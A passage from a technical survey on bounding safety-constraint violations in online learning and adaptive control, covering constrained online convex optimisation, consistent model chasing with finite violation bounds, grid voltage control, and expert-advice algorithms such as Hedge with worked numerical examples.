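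The learner finds a decision that satisfies every constraint so far and plays it in the next round. The new constraint may rule that decision out, but the severity of the violation is at most a constant times the distance from that decision to the next one the learner finds. The problem therefore reduces to finding a sequence of safe decisions that doesn't move far in total.

The basic setting ignores the effect of a controller's past inputs on the present state. *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) lets both the loss and the constraint depend on the current decision and the m before it. The learner knows the full effect of a decision only m rounds later, so the paper treats memory as delayed feedback. The resulting cumulative violation is still of order √T, against comparators that may change over time but must satisfy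 the constraint in every round. The loss and constraint functions must be convex in all m + 1 decisions, but the indicator loss is not convex.

### Why the count can still be large

None of these bounds limits the number of violations unless there is a gap, meaning a minimum size for any violation. If the severity is 0.01 at each of T = 10,000 steps, the cumulative violation is 100, or √T, but all 10,000 steps count as violations. Without a gap, even a constant bound on the cumulative violation doesn't limit the count.

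For example, let the decision be a number between 0 and 1, and let the loss be 1 minus that number, so the learner wants it to be large. In round t the decision must be at most

b(t) = 1/2 + 1/(2(t+1))

This limit falls from 3/4 in the first round towards 1/2. If the gradient-and-projection algorithm starts at 1, then in every later round it plays the previous round's limit, which is slightly above the current one. The severities add up to less than 1/2 however long the run lasts, but every round is a violation, so the count after 10,000 rounds is 10,000.

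The lower-bound construction of Balasundaram and colleagues behaves similarly. In two dimensions, it produces about T^(3/4) violations, each with severity about T^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, T = 10,000 gives 1,000 violations with a cumulative violation of 10.

Sinha and Vaze explain their result with a covering argument, which shows where the bound on the violation count fails. Suppose first that the learner has N options, one of which never violates the constraint. Hedge, a standard algorithm, picks options at random and favours those with low past losses. Its expected total loss is then at most a small multiple of ln N. This holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including the indicator loss, so it bounds the expected violation count with no gap.

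The argument handles a continuous set of decisions by replacing it with a grid that has a point within 1/T of every decision. The grid point closest to the comparator may then have a severity of about 1/T in every round, which adds only a constant to the cumulative violation. But its violation count may be T, so the grid no longer contains an option that is known to be safe.

Tightening solves this problem but increases the learner's loss. In the example with the falling limit, suppose the learner tightens the constraint by 0.01. After the first round it plays b(t−1) − 0.01, which violates the real limit only if the limit falls by more than 0.01 in one round. The learner violates the limit six times, all in the first six rounds, instead of 10,000 times. Its decisions are 0.01 lower than they would be without tightening, which adds about 100 to its total loss over the run.

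The same trade-off is available more generally if some fixed decision has a margin of at least M in every round. Because the constraints are convex, moving the best safe decision a fraction ε/M of the way towards this fixed decision gives it a margin of ε. The move adds an amount proportional to ε to the regret in each round, or order εT in total. If the cumulative violation of the tightened constraints is of order √T, the violation count is at most of order √T/ε. Choosing ε = T^(−1/4) makes both the count and the regret of order T^(3/4).

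The trade-off of Sinha and Vaze is somewhat better. With β = 2/3 and ε = T^(−1/3), the count and the regret are both of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms and the dependence on d. At T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 460, compared with 1,000 for the simpler choice. The count is sublinear in both cases but much larger than the cumulative violation in the original theorems.

### Zero violations when constraints change slowly

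A learner can keep the total violation much smaller if the constraint changes little between rounds. For constraints that change by at most δ per round, *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) obtains a total violation of order √(Tδ) + Tδ. This bound stays constant as T grows if δ is of order 1/T, but a constant total can still include a violation in every round, as the example of the falling limit shows.

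Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025), in *Safety in the Face of Adversity*, achieve a violation count of exactly 0. They assume that g changes by at most δ anywhere in the decision set between consecutive rounds. The learner picks a decision that would have satisfied last round's constraint with a margin of δ. Then:

g(t) ≤ g(t−1) + δ ≤ 0

The safety proof is one line long and doesn't need a gap. It works because δ limits how far the boundary can move before the learner can react.

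The learner needs a first decision that it already knows to be safe, and every round must have some decision that satisfies the constraint by at least a fixed positive margin. The learner must also see the whole function g(t) after each round, information that a controller lacks when it doesn't know the system's dynamics.

Enforcing safety also increases regret. Hamoud and colleagues compare the learner with the best safe decision in each round, which is a stronger comparator than a single fixed decision. For strongly convex losses, the regret bound is of order √((V + δT)T), where V is the total change in the loss functions. If the losses do not change and T is 10,000, this is about 100 for δ = 0.0001 and about 1,000 for δ = 0.01. If δ stays fixed as T grows, the bound grows linearly with T and no longer guarantees that the average regret per round approaches zero. The bounds are worse for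 losses that are convex but not strongly convex.

Another version of the method avoids solving a full constrained problem in every round. It assigns a penalty weight to the constraint and adjusts that weight by gradient steps. If the decision made with the old weight violates the tightened constraint, the weight must increase by a step large enough to restore safety at once. If the decision satisfies the constraint, the weight may decrease only by a small step. No single step size meets both requirements, whereas most online learning algorithms use one that is constant or steadily decreasing.

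### Step-wise violations in reinforcement learning

Xiong and colleagues study a problem in which the gap appears explicitly in the bound. An agent with A available actions moves among S states and learns over many episodes of H steps each, for T steps in total. Each state has an unknown safety cost between 0 and 1 and is unsafe if the cost exceeds a threshold, so g is the cost minus the threshold. When the agent visits a state, it observes the cost plus random noise. The agent aims to keep the cumulative violation over all T steps small, and safe steps do not offset unsafe ones.

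The agent must avoid unsafe states and also safe states from which it may be unable to stay safe, like the position of the car that can no longer stop. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode, marking a state as potentially unsafe if every action available there could lead to a state that is already marked. Some violations are unavoidable because the agent doesn't know at first which states are unsafe or where its actions lead. It assumes that everything is safe until the data show otherwise.

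After n visits to a state, the agent's estimate of its cost is accurate to within about 1/√n. If the state's severity is v, the agent needs about 1/v² visits to establish that it is unsafe. Each visit adds v to the cumulative violation, so the state contributes about 1/v in total. A state with a severity of 0.1 takes about 100 visits and contributes about 10, while one with a severity of 0.01 takes about 10,000 visits and contributes about 100. Milder violations contribute more because they are harder to distinguish from safe behaviour.

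If every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by at least C, the cumulative violation is at most of order S/C + S²AH², up to logarithmic factors. The second term covers cases where an action leads to a state it has never led to before. This can happen at most S²AH times, and each time it can cause violations in at most the H steps of one episode. Apart from the logarithmic factors, the bound does not grow with T.

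The same reasoning bounds the violation count. The agent visits each unsafe state about 1/C² times before learning to avoid it, so the count is of order S/C² + S²AH². Halving the gap C quadruples the first term of this bound, but only doubles the first term of the bound on cumulative violation.

When the gap is unknown, Xiong and colleagues prove an upper bound of order √(ST) on the cumulative violation, plus the same term for surprises. They also prove that any algorithm with sufficiently low regret in every such problem has an expected cumulative violation of at least order √(ST) in some of them. Severities are at most 1, so the violation count is at least as large as the cumulative violation, and the lower bound applies to the count as well.

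The violation count can be far larger than √(ST). Suppose the most rewarding state exceeds the threshold by much less than 1/√T. Even with T noisy measurements, an agent cannot reliably distinguish it from a state exactly at the threshold, which is safe. An agent that would use the state when it is safe will also use it when it is slightly unsafe, so its violation count grows in proportion to T.

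## Finite bounds on violations when the true model is in a known set

An agent that must learn a safety cost from noisy measurements, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues, may never find out that a state is slightly unsafe. The problem is easier for a controller that knows its safe set and observes its state, because only the dynamics are unknown. For this setting, Ho and colleagues prove that if the true dynamics belong to a known set of candidates, the number of violations over an infinite run stays below the same fixed number for all disturbances within their limits.

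### The algorithm

Each candidate model has a parameter θ, which is a list of numbers, and the designer knows a bounded set K that contains the true one. At every step the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds the latest transition to its data and removes from the consistent set every parameter that can't explain it. A parameter explains a transition if some disturbance within the bound would have led to the observed next state.
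2. It selects a parameter from the consistent set, and moves the selection no further than the data require.
3. It applies the input of a controller designed for the selected parameter.

For example, a car's brakes are known to slow it by between 4 and 8 metres per second each second. The car brakes fully for one second and loses 5.5 metres per second. Wind and slope can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second in either direction during that time, so the braking strength must be between 4.5 and 6.5. The algorithm keeps its selected value if it was 6, but has to change it if it was 7.

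Ho and colleagues call the selection step *consistent model chasing*. The algorithm acts as if the selected parameter were true until an observation contradicts it, and it never sends test signals to learn more about the system.

The consistent set is easy to compute when the parameters enter the equations linearly, even if the dynamics are nonlinear in the state. Each measured number then adds two linear inequalities, one for the largest possible disturbance in each direction, so the consistent set is a convex polyhedron. Many robot arms have this property because their equations of motion can be written as known functions multiplied by a constant vector of unknown parameters.

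### The constants M, ρ and γ

The controller in step 3 must tolerate some error in the parameter. Suppose it receives a parameter within distance ρ of the true one at every step, with an error that can change from step to step. M is then the largest possible number of violations over all true parameters in K, permitted disturbances and starting states. M is usually above 0, since the system may start outside the safe set and take time to return.

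Control theory often supplies M directly. For example, if the tracking error starts at 10 and the controller at least halves it at every step, the error exceeds a tolerance of 0.1 at most seven times.

The safe set limits how large ρ can be. In the one-dimensional example, the controller u = −θx with an error of at most ρ in θ gives a next state of size at most ρ|x| + 1. A persistent disturbance can hold the state near 1/(1 − ρ), so this value must be below the safety limit of 1 + ε. For ε = 0.1, ρ must be less than about 0.09. Ho proves that no finite M exists for this controller if ρ is at or above the threshold.

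The *competitive ratio* γ, which is unrelated to the discount factor γ of reinforcement learning, limits how far the algorithm moves its selection as points drop out of the consistent set. For any stretch of the run, let D be the greatest distance from any point of the consistent set at the start to the nearest point of the consistent set at the end. A selector that knew the future could move once, by at most D, to a point that stays consistent until the end of the stretch. The actual selector has competitive ratio γ if its total movement over any stretch is at most γD. Over the whole run, D is at most the diameter of K (the largest distance between two of its points), so the total movement is at most γ × diam(K).

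### The bound and its proof

The theorem of Ho and colleagues is:

violation count ≤ M × (2γ × diam(K)/ρ + 1)

With M = 3, γ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and a diameter of 2, the bound is 3 × (40 + 1) = 123 violations.

The proof cuts the run into phases. A new phase begins when the selected parameter is more than ρ/2 away from the current phase's first selection. All the selections in a phase are therefore within ρ/2 of its first selection and within ρ of its last. The last selection, b, is consistent with the data so far, so a system whose true parameter is b could have gone through the same states. On that system, the controller would have had a parameter within ρ of the truth at every step of the phase, so by the definition of M it would have made at most M violations.

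A stretch with more than M violations must therefore include a move of more than ρ/2. Since the total movement is at most γ × diam(K), there are at most 2γ × diam(K)/ρ such moves, and so at most 2γ × diam(K)/ρ + 1 phases.

The proof does not require the selected parameter to approach the true one, and the selected parameter can stay far away forever if it remains consistent with the data. The same argument bounds the violations in any part of the run, with the distance D for that part replacing diam(K). With the constants above, a part in which D is 0.05 has at most 6 violations, and a part in which the consistent set does not shrink has at most 3. Ho and colleagues summarise this as the algorithm making only informative mistakes.

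A controller with a larger ρ allows fewer phases. If ρ rises to 0.2 and M stays at 3, the bound falls from 123 to 63. But a controller that has to tolerate larger errors usually takes longer to recover, so M rises too, and the best ρ depends on the system.

Sometimes no single M covers every starting state, because a system that starts further out takes longer to return. The theorem then uses the value of M for the largest state the run can reach, which comes from a separate bound on the size of the state. If the designer knows only that a suitable ρ and a competitive selector exist, without knowing ρ, M or γ, the number of violations is still finite, but the theorem gives no explicit bound. The selected parameter's total movement is finite, so the parameter converges. From some step onwards it stays within ρ of its limit, and only finitely many violations can follow.

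These bounds assume that someone can design the robust controller. Ho and colleagues consider this a mild requirement, since a problem that is unsolvable with a nearly correct model is also unsolvable without one. But they acknowledge that some robust control problems are NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist, and that the design tends to become harder as ρ grows. Their theorem turns a solution for small uncertainty into one for large uncertainty, but even the small-uncertainty problem can be hard to solve.

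### Which parameter to select

If the consistent sets are convex, step 2 is an instance of *nested convex body chasing*. In this problem, a player sees a sequence of convex sets, each inside the one before, and must pick a point from each while moving as little as possible in total. Ho and colleagues use two existing selectors from research on online algorithms, both with known competitive ratios.

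The simpler rule is projection, which keeps the current selection while it remains consistent and otherwise moves it to the nearest consistent point. For n parameters, its ratio is (n − 1) × n^((n+1)/2). The other rule selects the *Steiner point*, which is the average, over all directions, of the outermost point of the set in each direction. Its ratio is n/2, so γ = 1 in the worked example corresponds to a system with two unknown parameters.

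For a larger system with ten parameters, the ratio is 5 for the Steiner point and about 2.8 million for projection. If the other constants stay the same, the violation bound is 603 for the Steiner point and about 340 million for projection. These bounds cover the worst possible sequence of sets, and projection may do far better on the sets a real system produces. Projection is also easier to compute than the Steiner point, which is an integral that software usually has to approximate.

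### A weaker bound for non-convex sets

The consistent set may not be convex if the parameters enter the dynamics nonlinearly, as the weights of a neural network do. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear whether any selector can then have a finite competitive ratio over the whole run. They prove a weaker bound for selectors that have ratio γ only over stretches of at most T steps. Such a selector always exists for T = 1, since it can move to a nearly closest consistent parameter, but finding that parameter may take too much computation.

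This theorem also requires more of the controller. Once the system is in the safe set, the controller must keep it there as long as the parameter error is at most ρ. The bound is then:

violation count ≤ M × (N(K, r) + 1), with r = (ρ/2γ) × T/(M + T)

N(K, r) is the *packing number*, the largest number of points that fit in K if every two of them are more than r apart. Within a phase, the controller doesn't leave the safe set once inside, so violations can happen only if the phase starts with one. Whenever a phase starts with a violation, the consistent set must recently have lost a point that was more than r from everything left in it. Later lost points come from what was left, so these points are pairwise more than r apart. There are therefore at most N(K, r) of them, which is why the packing number appears in the bound.

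The packing number grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With M = 3, γ = 1, ρ = 0.1 and T = 1, r is 0.0125. If K is an interval of length 2, it holds 160 points, which gives a bound of 483 violations instead of 123. A square with side 2 holds at least 160² points and a cube at least 160³, so the bound is at least 76,803 for two parameters and more than 12 million for three. If the consistent sets are convex, using the Steiner point gives a bound of about 315 for the same cube.

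A bound of 12 million violations has little practical value beyond proving that the violations eventually stop. The bound grows exponentially because no selector with limited total movement is available, so a good selector for non-convex sets would improve it directly.

### Finite counts and sublinear regret

A sublinear regret bound allows violations to continue forever, but over a short run it can be smaller than the finite bound. At T = 10,000, a regret bound of √T against a comparator with no violations allows 100 violations, while the finite bound in the worked example allows 123. At T = 1,000,000, the regret bound allows 1,000 and the finite bound still allows 123. The finite bound also implies that after some time the system stays in the safe set permanently.

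However, the theorem does not bound the time of the last violation. In the one-dimensional example, if the disturbance is 0 for a million steps, the state stays at 0 and the learner learns nothing about a. The first violation can still come shortly afterwards. An engineer therefore can't conclude from a long run without violations that the learning period is over.

This can also happen when the state isn't 0. Ho gives a case in which the range of a is [−5, 5], its true value is 1, and the only disturbance is 1/6 at the start. A controller that initially assumes a = 0 leaves the state at 1/6 forever. Each transition confines a to an interval of width 12 that covers the entire range, so the learner rules nothing out, but it also never violates the constraint.

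### The midpoint controller

With one unknown parameter a, the consistent set is the interval of values that the data still allow, and its Steiner point is the midpoint m. Ho's controller for the one-dimensional system applies u(t) = −m·x(t), which would bring the state to 0 if a equaled m and there were no disturbance.

Suppose a is between −5 and 5 and the safe set is |x| ≤ 1.1. An adversary that wants a large state chooses a = 5 and disturbances of 1:

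| Step | State | Possible values of a | Midpoint | Input | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 only | 5 | −30 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 only | 5 | −5 | 1 |

The first disturbance moves the state to 1 but gives no information about a, because a multiplies a state of 0. At the next step the state jumps to 6. This is possible only if a = 5 and the disturbance is 1, so the controller identifies a exactly. From then on it cancels a·x(t) completely, and the state never exceeds 1 again. The run has one violation, at step 2.

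This attack produces the largest state that the adversary can force against the midpoint controller, but it wastes the adversary's secret in a single step. A more patient adversary can cause five violations with the same a = 5. It uses disturbances of 0.3, −0.3, −1, −0.133, 0.725 and 1, and the states from step 1 onwards are:

0.3, 1.2, 1.6, 1.2, 1.15, 1.13

The last five are outside the safe set. At each step the adversary holds back enough that the controller cannot determine a. The largest state in this run is 1.6, compared with 6 in the run with one violation.

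Ho shows that the number of violations can grow only logarithmically with the uncertainty. Suppose the interval of possible values has length L and the state has size s. The midpoint is wrong by at most L/2, so the next state has size at most sL/2 + 1. Ho proves a stronger inequality, in which the size of the next state and the remaining uncertainty share that same budget:

size of next state + s × (new length) ≤ sL/2 + 1

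If the next state is larger than 1 + ε, the new length must be less than L/2. Every violation therefore cuts the interval to less than half its length. No further violation is possible once sL/2 is at most ε. Under this controller s never exceeds 1 + Δ, where [−Δ, Δ] is the initial range of a, so violations stop for good once L is at most 2ε/(1 + Δ). The interval starts with length 2Δ, which gives:

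violation count < 1 + log₂(Δ(1 + Δ)/ε)

For Δ = 5 and ε = 0.1, the count is at most 9, so the worst case is between 5 and 9. If Δ is 500, the bound rises only to 22.

The general theorem is much looser for the same controller. Ho and colleagues apply it to a scalar system and get a bound that grows with the square of the uncertainty, because the number of phases and the number of steps each phase may need are both proportional to the uncertainty. A phase may need that many steps because the state could be exponentially large when it begins. For Δ = 5, a known effect of the input, and a safe set about 2.7 times as wide as the largest disturbance, their formula gives a bound of about 550 violations, compared with 5 from the halving argument. This is only one system, but it suggests that the general bound should not be used to predict the number of violations.

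### The cart-pole test

Ho and colleagues tested their algorithm in simulation on a pole hanging from a cart. The controller had to swing the pole up by moving the cart and then balance it, which is much harder than the usual benchmark, where the pole starts upright. It also had to keep the cart within a fixed stretch of track and limit its acceleration. The measurements were noisy, and the controller could not reset the system and try again.

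The test used the same tuning for all 900 combinations of mass, length and friction, which Ho and colleagues describe as adversarially chosen. The robust controller combined a swing-up rule based on the pole's energy, a linear controller for balancing near the top, and a barrier function to enforce the limits. It was compared with the same controller given the true parameters. The table gives the share of runs that had completed the swing-up by each time.

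| Time | True parameters known | Learning online |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0% | 0% |
| 6 s | 40% | 20% |
| 12 s | 99% | 80% |
| 30 s | 100% | 95% |
| 50 s | 100% | 100% |

Every run succeeded. Ho and colleagues call the learner only marginally slower, which is accurate for most runs but not for the slowest ones. After 12 seconds, 20% of the learning runs were unfinished, compared with 1% of the runs with known parameters. About 45 of the 900 learning runs took more than 30 seconds.

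If the pole is required to be upright, each step before the swing-up is complete is a violation, so the completion time is roughly the number of violations multiplied by the step length. This count doesn't measure how often the cart broke its position or acceleration limits, which matters more for safety.

### Voltage control on an unknown grid

Yeh and colleagues use the same design to keep voltages in an electricity network within limits when the operator doesn't know how the network is connected. The problem is realistic because operators may reconfigure parts of a grid as often as every hour, and a utility may lack current information about solar panels and batteries it does not own.

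The network branches out from one substation like a tree. The squared voltages v at the other buses approximately follow

v(t+1) = v(t) + X·u(t) + w(t)

where u is the change in *reactive power*, a component of the power flow that operators adjust to raise or lower voltages. The disturbance w comes from changes in demand and generation. The unknown is the matrix X. Its entry for two buses is twice the total reactance (a form of electrical resistance to alternating current) of the lines that their paths to the substation have in common, so X depends on the layout of the grid.

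The guarantee needs three assumptions. The disturbance has a known upper limit η, X belongs to a known convex set, and the operator has enough reactive power that, for every candidate X and every permitted level of demand and generation, some setting keeps all voltages inside their limits by at least η + ε. The η allows for the disturbance and the ε for errors in X.

Under these assumptions, Yeh and colleagues prove a finite bound on the number of violations of the voltage limits. A simplified version of the argument looks only one step ahead. The controller selects a matrix X̂ and chooses u so that the predicted voltages are at least η + ε inside the limits. If a voltage still ends up outside, the prediction was wrong by more than η + ε. The disturbance can explain only η of this, so the error in X̂ must account for more than ε. Every matrix that is consistent with the new data therefore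 differs from X̂ by more than ε divided by the size of u. Each violation forces the selection to move at least that far, which gives, apart from the initial state:

violation count ≤ γ × (diameter of the parameter set) × (largest size of u)/ε

In this version, the bound doubles if the uncertainty about the grid doubles or if the spare margin ε halves. Yeh and colleagues also halved the bound from an earlier version of their work by improving the analysis, and they extended the analysis to disturbances whose true limit is unknown. The algorithm then treats that limit as one more parameter to select.

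Yeh and colleagues tested the controller in simulation on a 56-bus distribution system of the utility Southern California Edison. One set of tests used the linear equation above, and another used a more realistic nonlinear model in which the operator could observe and control only part of the network. They report that in both, the controller ruled out wrong layouts quickly enough to keep the grid stable. Partial knowledge of the layout or of individual lines can improve its performance. For example, knowing where the paths to two buses separate fixes a relation between entries of X.

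The simulations are stronger evidence for this controller than any number from the bound. With 55 buses besides the substation, a symmetric matrix X has 1,540 separate entries. The simulations used projection to select the matrix, and for that many parameters Ho and colleagues give projection a ratio with more than 2,000 digits. The Steiner point would have a ratio of 770. The theory therefore guarantees that the violations end, but the evidence that they end quickly with projection comes from the simulations.

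### When the set is wrong or the system changes

If the true parameter is outside K, the data may eventually rule out every candidate, leaving the consistent set empty and the algorithm with nothing to select. In the one-dimensional example with the range [−5, 5], suppose a is 7. The state moves to 1, and a disturbance of −1 then takes it to 6. The only value in the range consistent with this is 5, so the controller cancels 5·x(t) and leaves a growth factor of 2. Without further disturbances the next state is 12, which is inconsistent with every value in the range. If the controller kept using 5 anyway, the state would double at every step.

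The bound holds as long as some candidate in the set explains the data so far, because the proof needs nothing more. It therefore holds even if the set omits the true model, provided one member can explain everything the system does. If no candidate remains consistent with the data, or the number of violations exceeds the bound, one of the assumptions must be false, so either event is a useful alarm. The theorem doesn't cover what the controller should do after that, so a real system would need a backup.

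A single disturbance above the assumed limit can have the same effect as a wrong set. The consistent set never grows, so if one bad measurement rules out the true parameter, later data can't bring it back. Ho warns that even rounding errors can cause this when the state is very close to 0, because the calculation divides by the state, so he treats such states as exactly 0. To guard against these errors more generally, a designer can choose a larger K or a larger disturbance limit. A larger K raises the violation bound, while a larger disturbance limit makes each observation less informative and requires more room inside the safe set.

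The guarantee also depends on the parameter staying constant. Suppose a can change at every step within [−Δ, Δ], and the adversary chooses it after seeing the input. The adversary can always give a·x(t) and the disturbance the same sign as the input, so the next state has size at least Δ|x(t)| + 1. With Δ = 5, the state's size is at least 1, 6, 31 and 156 over four successive steps, whatever the controller does. Past observations don't help because they give no information about the next value of a. Ho shows that a controller can keep the state bounded in this game only if Δ is less than 1.

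Keeping the violation count finite is harder still. For Δ below 1, the adversary can drive the state towards 1/(1 − Δ), which exceeds 1.1 when Δ > 1/11. No controller can then prevent infinitely many violations of |x| ≤ 1.1. If Δ ≤ 1/11, a controller that always plays u = 0 never violates the constraint, so learning is unnecessary.

Many real systems fall between these extremes, changing slowly or occasionally. When a parameter drifts, old data can rule out values that have since become correct, so the consistent sets are no longer nested and the total movement of the selection has no fixed limit. Ho points to later work that handles linear systems of this kind with a more general form of convex body chasing. When changes are rare and the operator knows about them, as with a planned reconfiguration of a grid, the algorithm can start again from the full set K. The bound then applies anew after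 each restart, so with a bound of 123 and a new layout every hour, the guarantee would allow 2,952 violations a day.

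## Regret in the number of violations against the best controller

The finite bounds of Ho and colleagues apply only to a controller that stops violating safety once its model is nearly right. An operator may instead have only a list of a hundred ready-made controllers, each of which occasionally lets the system leave the safe set. The best controller on the list is then a reasonable comparator.

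### Choosing a controller at random

Suppose the system runs for T episodes that all start from the same state. The learner picks one of N controllers before each episode, and afterwards it finds out which of the N would have let the system leave the safe set. A controller's loss for the episode is 1 if the system would have left under it and 0 otherwise, so a failed episode counts as one violation.

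If a learner chooses controllers by a deterministic rule, an adversary that knows the rule can predict each choice and make only that controller fail. After 10,000 episodes, the learner has 10,000 violations. With 100 controllers to choose from, at least one has failed 100 times or fewer, so the regret is at least 9,900.

The learner can avoid this by drawing its controller at random. If it picks controller i with probability p(i), its expected loss in an episode is

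Σ p(i) × ℓ(i)

When the learner picks a controller at random, its expected loss is linear in the probabilities it assigns to the controllers, even though the indicator loss is not convex in the state or the input. Online learning has good algorithms for linear losses, and the learner can use them to choose these probabilities.

The learner has to draw one controller at random and use it, rather than average the control inputs of several controllers. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) distinguishes the two methods by whether the average is taken inside or outside the loss. If one controller steers left around a pillar and another steers right, choosing one at random is safe, but averaging their inputs steers the vehicle into the pillar.

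### Exponential weights

The Hedge algorithm, also known as exponential weights, chooses controller i with probability proportional to exp(−η × L(i)). Here L(i) is the number of violations controller i would have had so far, and η is a learning rate. Each further violation multiplies a controller's weight by e^(−η).

The regret bound comes from tracking the total weight W, which starts at N. If q is the learner's chance of a violation in some episode, then W shrinks in that episode by the factor

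1 − q(1 − e^(−η)) ≤ exp(−ηq + η²/8)

The inequality is a standard one due to Hoeffding. After T episodes, W is therefore at most N × exp(−η × E + η²T/8), where E is the learner's expected violation count. But W is also at least the weight of the best controller, exp(−η × L*), where L* is that controller's count. Taking logarithms gives:

E − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8

The best choice is η = √(8 ln N/T), which makes the right-hand side √(T ln N/2). *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates this result from a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For T = 10,000 and N = 100, η is about 0.06 and the regret is at most about 152. If the best controller fails in 300 episodes, the learner's expected number of failures is at most 452.

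This choice of η requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that a decreasing learning rate, √(4 ln N/t) in episode t, gives a regret bound of √(T ln N) without knowing T. In the example, this bound is about 215.

When the best controller rarely fails, 152 is too pessimistic. Hazan analyses a close relative of the algorithm that multiplies a controller's weight by 1 − ε after each violation, and proves:

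E ≤ (1 + ε) × L* + ln N/ε

If L* is 25 and ε is 0.43, the bound is about 46 violations, compared with 177 from the general formula. The regret of 21 does not depend on the number of episodes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret of order √(L* × ln N) + ln N is the best possible.

### When one controller never violates

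If the learner knows that some controller on the list never fails, it can discard every controller that does. A deterministic learner that tries the remaining controllers in a fixed order can still have 99 violations with 100 controllers, because each time the adversary can make the next controller in the order fail and no other.

A learner that picks uniformly among the survivors does much better. If n controllers are left and k of them fail in an episode, its chance of a violation is k/n. This is at most 1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−k+1), one term for each controller that drops out. Over the whole run the terms add up to at most

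1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2 ≈ 4.2

The learner therefore incurs at most about 4.2 violations in expectation if the adversary fixes all losses in advance. The worst case is when the bad controllers fail one per episode. If all 99 fail at once, the learner incurs only 0.99 violations in expectation, because it observes every failure and never picks those controllers again.

Changing controllers after every episode may be inconvenient, so the learner might prefer to keep each controller until it fails. If the losses are fixed in advance, the expected number of violations is the same, because the current controller is still equally likely to be any of the survivors. But an adversary that sees the learner's past choices knows which controller is in use and can make it fail every time, which brings the count back to 99. Drawing again at random in every episode keeps the bound of 4.2 even against this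 adversary, as long as it sets the losses before it sees the draw.

### Seeing only one outcome

Full feedback is a lot to ask for. In a real test, the operator usually sees only what the chosen controller did.

Suppose again that 99 controllers fail in every episode and one never does. A learner that observes only the outcomes of the controllers it runs has to try them one at a time. If it discards each controller that fails, it tries 49.5 bad controllers on average before it finds the good one, and still never more than 99.

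If every controller fails sometimes, the learner can estimate the missing losses. The algorithm *Exp3* divides the observed loss by the probability of having chosen that controller and records 0 for the others, so a failure by a controller that had a 10% chance of being chosen counts as 10. These estimates are right on average but noisy, and the regret rises to order √(TN), ignoring logarithms. That is about 1,000 in the example, compared with 152 under full feedback.

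### A braking rule with infinitely many thresholds

All of these bounds grow with N, but many controllers have a parameter that can take any value in a range. For example, suppose a car receives a reading between 0 and 1 that rises as the car gets faster or closer to a stop line. The car brakes if the reading exceeds θ, but the right θ is unknown because it depends on the brakes. After each decision, the learner finds out whether braking was necessary.

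With only 100 candidate values of θ, a deterministic learner could follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, leaving at most 50, then 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, so the learner makes at most six mistakes. This works because the decision is yes or no, so when the majority is wrong, every candidate in it is wrong.

With infinitely many candidates, an adversary can cause a mistake in every round. It starts with a reading of 0.5. If the learner brakes, the adversary declares that braking was unnecessary, so θ is at least 0.5, and the next reading is 0.75. If the learner doesn't brake, the adversary declares that it should have, and the next reading is 0.25. The adversary keeps bisecting the interval that remains, so after any number of rounds, some threshold still agrees with every answer. A learner that randomises still makes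 5,000 mistakes on average in 10,000 rounds if the adversary decides each answer by a coin flip.

The *Littlestone dimension* measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. It is defined using binary trees with a reading at each branching point, where the left branch means "no need to brake" and the right branch means "brake". The dimension is the greatest depth of a complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. Nick Littlestone proved in 1988 that it equals the smallest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee when some rule in the class is always right. Filmus and colleagues prove the equivalent result for randomised learners, using half the average depth of a tree instead of its depth.

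A tree of depth d needs at least 2^d different rules, so 100 rules have dimension at most 6, which matches the majority vote's bound. The thresholds on [0, 1] have infinite dimension, but the adversary needs readings of unlimited precision to force mistakes without limit. A 16-bit sensor has 65,536 possible readings, so only 65,537 thresholds behave differently on it, and the majority vote makes at most 16 mistakes. For a single threshold, the infinite dimension comes partly from treating readings as exact real numbers.

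### Readings that stay away from the threshold

One way to rule out endless bisection is to assume a margin. Suppose no reading is within 0.01 of the true θ. The learner keeps track of the interval in which θ must lie and brakes if the reading is above the midpoint. After a mistake, θ must lie in the part of the interval beyond the reading, which is at most half of it and has to be at least 0.01 long. A mistake therefore requires an interval of length at least 0.02. The lengths before successive mistakes are at most

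1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.0625, 0.03125

and the next one would be too short, so the learner makes at most six mistakes. With a margin of 0.001 it makes at most nine.

This logarithmic dependence on the margin γ is better than the classical dependence on 1/γ². For linear rules with d readings, *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) contrasts the Perceptron algorithm's bound of order 1/γ² with bounds of order d × log(1/γ). For γ = 0.01, 1/γ² is 10,000. However, the Perceptron bound does not grow with d.

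They also drop the assumption that some rule is always right, and instead weaken the comparator by counting a mistake against it whenever it would misjudge any reading within γ of the actual one. For thresholds and γ = 0.01, the learner can round each reading to the nearest of 50 points, spaced so that every reading is within 0.01 of one. A comparator that gets a reading right under the stricter count also gets the rounded reading right. Only 51 thresholds behave differently on 50 points, so exponential weights has regret of at most √(T ln 51/2), or about 140 for T = 10,000. Rounding works here because the comparator has to be right on a whole neighbourhood, whereas it failed for the violation count in online convex optimisation because the nearest grid point could be slightly unsafe in every round.

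### Noisy readings

Another remedy limits how precisely the adversary can choose a reading. A reading is *σ-smooth* if no set of values is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, the adversary can confine the reading to an interval of width 0.01 but no narrower. Sensor noise spread evenly over a hundredth of the range has this effect.

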